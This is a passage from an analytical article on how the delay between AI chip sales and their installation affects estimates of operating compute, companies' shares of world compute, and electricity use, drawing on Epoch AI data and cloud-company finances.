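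Long contracts can also delay the drop in sales that Epoch AI expects. Alphabet had $707.0 billion of future commitments on June 30, most of them under long-term supply agreements that generally run through 2030. A buyer with such agreements may have to keep accepting hardware even if its buildings are behind schedule. Sales in late 2026 partly reflect decisions companies made when they expected their sites to be ready on time.

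#### When storing chips makes sense

Epoch AI allows that customers may hoard chips for a while, but it doesn't estimate how long they could keep doing so.

A rough calculation suggests that a few months of storage can be worthwhile. At an assumed interest rate of 6%, financing a $3 million rack costs $15,000 a month. Each month in storage also uses up a sixtieth of the rack's five-year life, worth $50,000. Six months of storage would therefore cost about $390,000.

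Running the rack earns much more than that. Epoch AI cites an August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey that put the price of a GB300 at $3.96 an hour on a three-year rental. At that price, a rack in constant use brings in about $208,000 a month before electricity and other expenses. If ordering early gets the rack running two months sooner, the extra revenue roughly pays for six months of storage.

Storing a rack for two years would cost about $1.6 million, more than half its price. That would be worthwhile only if the company expected an extremely long chip shortage, especially since NVIDIA releases a faster product roughly every year. Companies are therefore unlikely to store racks for years on purpose, though they can still end up doing so when a site is repeatedly delayed.

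Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) argue in SemiAnalysis's *Datacenters 2027* that data center construction is accelerating and that the shortage could move to chips. They count more than 24 GW in advanced construction at 40 campuses, all due in 2027. A cloud company that believes this has another reason to take racks now, because it expects to have buildings for them soon, when chips may be scarce.

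If the forecast is right, any backlog should shrink in 2027, since 24 GW is nearly twice what Zitron's 4.8 million GPUs would need. But new chips would compete for the same space, and not everyone accepts the forecast. The investor Brad Gerstner expects only about 25 GW to open worldwide in 2027, compared with the 43 GW he attributes to SemiAnalysis.

#### Who could pay for a stockpile

The largest companies could afford to store chips for a year or more. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet had about $162 billion of cash and marketable securities, not counting $80 billion of SpaceX shares that it couldn't yet freely sell. It has also been borrowing, and the market value of its outstanding notes doubled in six months to $94.9 billion.

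Amazon has less cash to spare. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion in a year, according to Nusca. The racks that Amazon expected to receive early in August and September were worth about $8 billion, a seventh of that change. 龙 reports that Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs AWS's AI infrastructure, expects free cash flow to stay negative for the next few years. Amazon's management evidently thinks it can finance a long period of heavy spending, even if some of the hardware has to wait.

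Where's Your Ed At's *The More You Buy, The More You Lose* puts the largest cloud companies' debt at $557 billion, up from about $250 billion in March 2022. It also cites a Nikkei report that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have more than $1.35 trillion of obligations that aren't on their balance sheets. That figure includes data centers and GPUs that suppliers have yet to deliver, so much of it is future spending rather than money already borrowed.

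As purchases increase, the stockpile of waiting GPUs also has to grow for the wait to stay the same length. NVIDIA's data center revenue has been growing fast enough to double in a year. At that rate, a $200 billion stockpile would have to reach $400 billion a year later to keep the wait constant. The extra $200 billion is as much as Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026. Even the largest companies would struggle to finance such increases for several years without earning revenue from the hardware.

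CoreWeave could not afford to hold idle chips for long. Its net interest expense was $640 million in the second quarter of 2026, a quarter of its revenue. In the third quarter, interest rose to $846 million and spending exceeded operating cash flow by $7.5 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). Customers paid $2.1 billion in advance, and the company expects about $9 billion of prepayments.

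CoreWeave has also ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). It can draw most of its term loans only as data centers go into operation. A customer that pays in advance might finance some waiting racks, but it would probably want to know when it could use them.

Epoch AI's argument is therefore strongest for companies like CoreWeave and for waits of several years, and much weaker for a company with Alphabet's resources and a wait of six months. A few very large companies do most of the buying, so total sales could stay high for several quarters after smaller buyers can no longer afford to store chips.

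### What rental prices can show

Rental prices are evidence about the chips that are already running. Silicon Data's index for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, stood at $6.01 per GPU-hour in October 2026. That was about 40% above January's low of $4.29 and just under March's record of $6.11. The index covers short-term rentals from cloud companies other than the largest.

Rental prices can stay high despite a large stock of unused chips, because a GPU in a warehouse supplies no computing time and so doesn't compete with the GPUs that customers can rent today. The high price therefore shows that operating chips are scarce relative to demand. 龙 quotes Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs as saying that older chips were also renting well in October, including the H100 and even the A100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020.

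An analyst can't tell from the rental price alone why operating chips are scarce. The average price equals customers' total spending divided by the number of GPU-hours they rent. Suppose that the stock of chips sold doubled between January and October, as growth of 2.5 times a year implies, and that the deployment lag stayed the same. The number of available GPU-hours would also double, so customers' spending would have to reach 2.8 times its January level for the price to rise 40%.

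If the lag lengthened by four and a half months over the same period because racks were going into storage, the operating stock would grow to only 1.4 times its initial size. The price would still rise 40% if spending doubled.

| What happened from January to October | Growth in GPU-hours | Growth in spending | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag unchanged, very strong demand | 2.0 times | 2.8 times | +40% |
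| Lag 4.5 months longer, weaker demand growth | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | +40% |

Total spending on GPU rental would help separate the two cases, but it is hard to measure. CoreWeave's revenue grew 168% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $3.66 billion, but most of that comes from multiyear contracts rather than the short-term market that the index covers. Large companies also use many GPUs for their own products and pay no rent on them.

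The timing weakens the case that stored chips caused the price increase. The index rose from its January low to its record by March, months before the early deliveries that Amazon's emails describe. In October it was slightly below that record. Other companies could have been storing chips in the winter, but the increase could equally have come from a surge in demand.

Rental prices are more informative about why chips might be waiting. At $6.01 per GPU per hour, 72 GPUs in constant use would bring in about $316,000 a month. An owner with power and cooling available would lose that revenue by leaving them in storage, so high prices make it unlikely that many owners are holding back chips they could run. High prices are consistent with racks that can't run because their site is behind schedule.

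An operator that lacks power but has GB300s in storage could replace its H100s with them and get about 65% more computing from each megawatt of IT power. If many companies had large backlogs, some would have a strong incentive to do this. But a hall built for air-cooled H100 servers may need new cooling and stronger floors before it can hold a GB300 rack, and the operator would lose revenue during the work. While H100s still rent at good prices, it could make sense to keep them running even with GB300s in storage.

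## How published compute estimates treat the delay

Epoch AI used two deployment lags in its May 2026 estimate of the world's AI computing power. It estimated that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. Assuming a one-quarter lag, about 16 million of those (80%) were operating by then. Assuming a two-quarter lag, about 12 million (60%) were.

Epoch AI used a delay of one quarter as its reference scenario, with CoreWeave's installation time as a guide. If a rack spends six weeks at the server maker, that leaves seven weeks for transport, storage, installation and testing, which is feasible unless the site is still waiting for equipment such as chillers.

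The assumed lag changes estimates of operating compute more than the largest known error in the sales data does. That error was in Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon then disclosed a figure of 1.4 million, which lowered the estimated world total by about 0.7 million H100e. Assuming a lag of two quarters instead of one lowers the estimated operating stock by 4 million H100e.

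Amazon said those chips had "landed". If that means they were already running, subtracting a lag would count the delay twice. The error would be small, because Voronoi puts Amazon's sales in the last quarter of 2025 at 221,000 H100e, about 1% of the world total.

### Shares of the world's compute

The lag also affects how large a share of the world's AI computing power the leading developers appear to have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.19 million for Anthropic and 0.62 million for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The table divides these estimates by the three possible world totals.

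| | No lag (20 million H100e) | One quarter (16 million) | Two quarters (12 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9% | 11% | 15% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | 18% | 22% | 30% |

In May, Epoch AI estimated the three developers' joint share at roughly 20% to 30%. Their totals come mainly from the power capacity of data centers they were already using, so assuming a longer lag leaves those totals almost unchanged. It lowers the estimate of chips running elsewhere, which raises the developers' share. Dividing their totals by all chips sold would understate the share, because some of those chips are not yet running.

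The choice of lag also affects forecasts. Epoch AI asks how long OpenAI and Anthropic can keep growing faster than the industry before they use most of the world's compute. In its illustration, their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third annually, from 20% to about 80% within five years. The 16 million total is also a third larger than the 12 million total, which equals one year's growth in share. Choosing the two-quarter lag therefore brings forward when the two companies reach any given share by up to a year.

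### The lag in Epoch AI's company models

In September 2026, Epoch AI published models of the computing power available to five developers. The models' estimate of the lag has a median of about one quarter and a 90% range of 0.5 to 2 quarters, so the typical chip probably starts running between six weeks and six months after its sale.

The evidence is thin, and Epoch AI cites installation times only from CoreWeave, yet its range gives long delays a low probability. The range follows a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side, but it still implies only about a 1% chance that the typical lag exceeds eight months and about a 1 in 2,000 chance that it exceeds a year. Zitron's estimate of stored GPUs would require a lag of 8 to 14 months. Continued growth in chip sales is some evidence against lags that long, but probably not enough to justify odds of 100 to 1 against them.

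The range describes uncertainty about the typical lag, not differences between racks. Some racks could wait a year without contradicting it.

#### Meta and Google

Epoch AI bases its estimates of Meta's and Google's chips on purchases, so it has to subtract chips that aren't running yet. The table shows its median estimates for the end of 2025, with 90% ranges in parentheses.

| | Owned | Operational share | Operating |
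|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2.31 million H100e (1.87–2.84 million) | 74% (62–91%) | 1.72 million H100e (1.31–2.29 million) |
| Google | 4.98 million H100e (4.25–5.85 million) | 69% (55–88%) | 3.42 million H100e (2.62–4.55 million) |

About 0.6 million of Meta's H100e and 1.6 million of Google's were therefore not yet available. The available share was lower for Google because its stock was growing faster, not because Epoch AI thinks Google installs chips more slowly. Google owned 3.7 times as much computing power as a year earlier, compared with 2.8 times for Meta, so a larger share of its chips was new.

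The 2025 models use a slightly longer lag than the stated median of one quarter. They draw the operational share directly from a lognormal distribution, using a range whose ends correspond to lags of two quarters and half a quarter. For Google, those ends are 55% and 87%. The median share is their geometric mean, 69%, which under steady growth corresponds to a lag of 1.25 quarters, halfway between the two lags.

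A lag of exactly one quarter would give about 74% for Google and 79% for Meta, or 3.7 million and 1.8 million H100e operating, respectively. In May, Epoch AI put Google's figure at around 4 million with a one-quarter lag. The differences are well within the published ranges, but two estimates that both use a lag of "about one quarter" can still differ by more than half a million H100e for one company.

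For the end of 2024, Epoch AI samples the lag from a distribution with a median of one quarter. It estimates that Google was operating 0.96 million of the 1.36 million H100e it owned, and Meta 0.56 million of its 0.83 million. Epoch AI uses a slightly longer lag for 2025, which makes both companies' operating stock appear to grow a little more slowly than it would with the same lag in both years.

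Neither company devotes all its chips to its AI lab. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs has about half of Meta's operating stock, and that most of the rest runs recommendation systems for advertising and other content. A small amount of rented capacity brings the estimate for the lab to about 1 million H100e. Epoch AI applies no lag to the rented capacity because it calculates that amount from Meta's cloud spending.

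The delay is a smaller source of error in the lab's total than the division of chips within Meta. With the other inputs at their medians, varying the operational share from 62% to 91% moves the total from about 0.84 million to 1.18 million H100e. Varying the lab's share of Meta's chips over its range of 33% to 81% moves the total from 0.66 million to 1.48 million. The delay is also a smaller source of error than the division of chips for Google DeepMind, whose share of Google's chips could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

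#### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this as capacity already in use, so it doesn't subtract chips that aren't running yet. To estimate compute, it still needs to know which chips were using the power, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of types as NVIDIA's sales one lag earlier. Blackwell sales only began in late 2024, so with a longer lag, the estimate assigns more of the 1.3 GW OpenAI added in 2025 to older Hopper chips. This lowers the estimate of OpenAI's compute, because Hopper chips provide less compute per megawatt. A Hopper H100 needs 1,453 watts of IT power, which gives about 690 H100e per megawatt. A Blackwell GB200 GPU needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e,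 which gives about 1,210 H100e per megawatt.

If Blackwell chips accounted for 70% of the added power, OpenAI would have gained about 1.37 million H100e during the year. If they accounted for 50%, it would have gained 1.23 million from the same power capacity.

Epoch AI reports that even for a company whose power is known, uncertainty about the lag alone multiplies the compute estimate by anything from 0.83 to 1.16. This turns the median of 1.74 million H100e into a range of about 1.4 million to 2.0 million.

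Epoch AI's check on this result doesn't require an assumption about deployment lag. It starts with OpenAI's cloud spending, reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025, estimates the rate of spending at the end of the year, and divides that rate by typical rental prices. The median estimate is 1.64 million H100e, close to the power-based figure. The check can't determine the length of the lag, because its range of 1.14 million to 2.41 million is wider than the effect of any plausible delay.

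The lag has even less effect on the other two estimates, for Anthropic and xAI. Epoch AI bases Anthropic's total on an OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. Epoch allows for uncertainty about how much computing each megawatt provides, partly because of the lag. Its estimate for xAI comes mostly from records of the Colossus sites.

#### Using the same lag throughout

An analyst who tests a longer lag should apply it to the companies as well as to the world total. If the 0.83 multiplier corresponds to a two-quarter lag, OpenAI's total falls to about 1.45 million H100e. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI then together account for 27% of the 12 million H100e operating worldwide, compared with 30% if OpenAI's total stays fixed.

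The correction matters more when Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are included, but Epoch AI's conclusion that the five developers had less than half of the world's computing power holds for either lag. The September medians for all five add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million. However, a two-quarter lag would also reduce the number of operating chips at Google and Meta, and the five-developer total would fall to about 5.3 million, or 45%.

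### Sales totals reported as capacity

Many published figures do not account for this delay. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* announced a total of more than 15 million H100e. It describes the data as covering accelerators "sold or delivered" but also calls the total "cumulative global AI compute capacity". Epoch AI says in its FAQ that it tries to count chips that are ready to install, which may not be online yet.

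Press coverage repeated Epoch AI's total without distinguishing chips sold from chips in use. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that global computing capacity "now exceeds" that amount, which readers would reasonably take to mean chips in use. Epoch AI's wording makes this mistake easy, because its chart of the same data refers to "total available computing capacity". Epoch AI says only in the notes below the chart that the data track sales and that the computing power actually available may differ.

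At the growth rate of the time, about 11.4 million of the 15 million H100e would have been operating on the date the sales data ended if the lag was one quarter, and 8.7 million if it was two.

However, the sales data were more than two months old when The Decoder wrote about them. The NVIDIA figures stopped in October 2025, and by the end of December vendors had sold about 20 million H100e. If the deployment lag was one quarter, about 16 million were running, so The Decoder's statement was correct for January because the delay in publishing the data roughly canceled the delay in installing the chips. If the lag was two quarters, only 12 million were running, and The Decoder's figure of 15 million was 25% too high.

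An analyst who later looks up sales for September 2025 and treats them as the operating stock on that date will still overstate the stock, no matter how old the data were when Epoch AI released them.

The delay can also distort estimates of each country's computing power. Based on customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A chip that has cleared customs may still be in a warehouse. If the delay is the same everywhere and each country's stock grows at the same rate, each country's share of operating compute equals its share of compute sold. But if American data centers, short of power, took two quarters to install chips and everyone else took one, the American share of operating compute would be about 67% at recent growth rates.

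### From chip sales to electricity use

Estimates of AI's electricity use can start from the same sales data. The Decoder reported that the chips in Epoch AI's January total required more than 10 GW, roughly twice what New York City consumes. That figure is the rated power of the chips alone, and Epoch AI says a data center typically draws about twice as much.

The effect of the lag can be calculated from the quarterly data that Epoch AI published in January. The rated power of all chips sold by the end of September 2025 totals 10.9 GW, up from 8.8 GW three months earlier and 7.1 GW six months earlier.

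| Deployment lag | Operating share of rated power | Operating share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 81% | 76% |
| Two quarters | 65% | 58% |

The electricity figure falls less than the computing power figure because the waiting chips tend to be the newest and most efficient. An analyst who applied the 76% from an estimate of computing power to electricity would underestimate the AI industry's electricity demand by about 5%.

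Annual electricity use depends on the average stock of chips over the year. The next table covers the 12 months to September 2025. It doubles the chips' rated power to include the rest of the data center and assumes that the sites drew an average of 70% of their capacity, the midpoint of the 60% to 80% range that Epoch AI considers typical.

| Deployment lag | Average rated power of operating chips | Electricity used in the year |
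|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 GW | 88 TWh |
| One quarter | 5.6 GW | 69 TWh |
| Two quarters | 4.3 GW | 53 TWh |

Ignoring the lag would therefore make the annual figure 28% too high if the lag is one quarter and 67% too high if it is two. These errors are larger than those for the end of the period because the average includes some of the chip stock's faster growth in 2024.

Several omissions in The Decoder's 10 GW figure roughly offset one another. Doubling 10.9 GW to account for the rest of the data center gives about 22 GW. Assuming a one-quarter lag lowers that to 17.6 GW, and assuming the hardware runs at 60% to 80% of capacity lowers average use to between 10.5 and 14 GW. The published figure was therefore close to a plausible estimate of actual consumption at the end of September 2025, although it measured something else.

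#### Starting from production or server shipments

A study can also start from the number of chips factories produce or the number of finished servers that server makers ship. These two starting points need different lags, even if every rack starts running on the same day.

Suppose a chip spends six weeks between packaging and sale, six weeks at the server maker, and six more weeks reaching users. The right lag is then 18 weeks for a study based on production, 12 weeks for one based on chip sales, and six weeks for one based on server shipments. The rated power of chips sold grew by a factor of about 2.65 in the year to September 2025. At that rate, operational chips would make up 71% of chips produced, 80% of chips sold, and 89% of chips in shipped servers. Using the 12-week lag in a production-based study would overstate electricity use by about 12%.

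The difference is greatest for a new chip. Epoch AI cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce about 180,000 of Amazon's Trainium3 chips in 2025, based on how much packaging capacity TSMC had allocated to them. Trainium3 became generally available only that December. Even if the forecast was right, those chips could have used only a little electricity in 2025, and a study that assumed a full year's consumption would overstate their use many times over. Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of its sales estimates at the time because it had so little evidence.

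A study that counts server shipments avoids the uncertainty about who takes delivery from NVIDIA, because the server maker has finished its work by the time the count begins. It still doesn't account for any time racks spend in staging, as some of Amazon's do.

### An estimate for late 2026

The following estimate of the operating stock is a calculation that extends Epoch AI's reported trend of 2.5-fold annual growth in quarterly sales. Epoch AI updated its sales data on November 24, 2026, but has not published this estimate.

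Vendors had sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Voronoi's figures imply that the five largest vendors sold about 4.5 million of those in the final quarter. If quarterly sales then followed the trend, vendors sold 5.7 million H100e in the first quarter of 2026, 7.1 million in the second and 9.0 million in the third. That brings the total sold to about 42 million by September 30, 2026.

| Deployment lag | Operating on September 30, 2026 | Share of sold stock |
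|---|---|---|
| None | 42 million H100e | 100% |
| Half a quarter | 37 million | 89% |
| One quarter | 33 million | 79% |
| Two quarters | 26 million | 61% |
| Three quarters | 20 million | 48% |

Epoch AI's range for the lag, half a quarter to two quarters, therefore puts the operating stock at 26 million to 37 million H100e.

Adding up sales by vendor gives a slightly lower estimate of the stock of chips sold. Based on its revenue, NVIDIA sold about 12 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, assuming the chips were all GB300s. That assumption is reasonable for most of the period, because Epoch AI says that NVIDIA had recognized no sales of its newer Rubin chips by July. Broadcom shipped Google 2 million H100e in the third quarter, double the second quarter's amount, according to Epoch AI. If the first quarter was similar to the second, Google received about 4 million in total. Amazon,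 AMD and Huawei might add another 2 million.

These figures bring the sold stock to about 38 million. Sales may have grown slightly more slowly than the trend, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant. The two methods differ by about 4 million H100e, and adding one quarter to the lag has more than twice that effect.

If the lag was one quarter in both years, the operating stock grew from about 12 million H100e in September 2025 to 33 million a year later, a factor of 2.7. If the lag lengthened to two quarters by September 2026, as it might have if many companies were storing racks the way Amazon does, the stock grew by a factor of only 2.1.

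The same sales figures give an estimate for December 31, 2026. With a one-quarter lag, about 42 million H100e will be operating according to the trend, or 38 million according to the vendor count. With a two-quarter lag, the trend gives 33 million. Neither lag requires estimating sales that vendors have yet to report, but a shorter one would.
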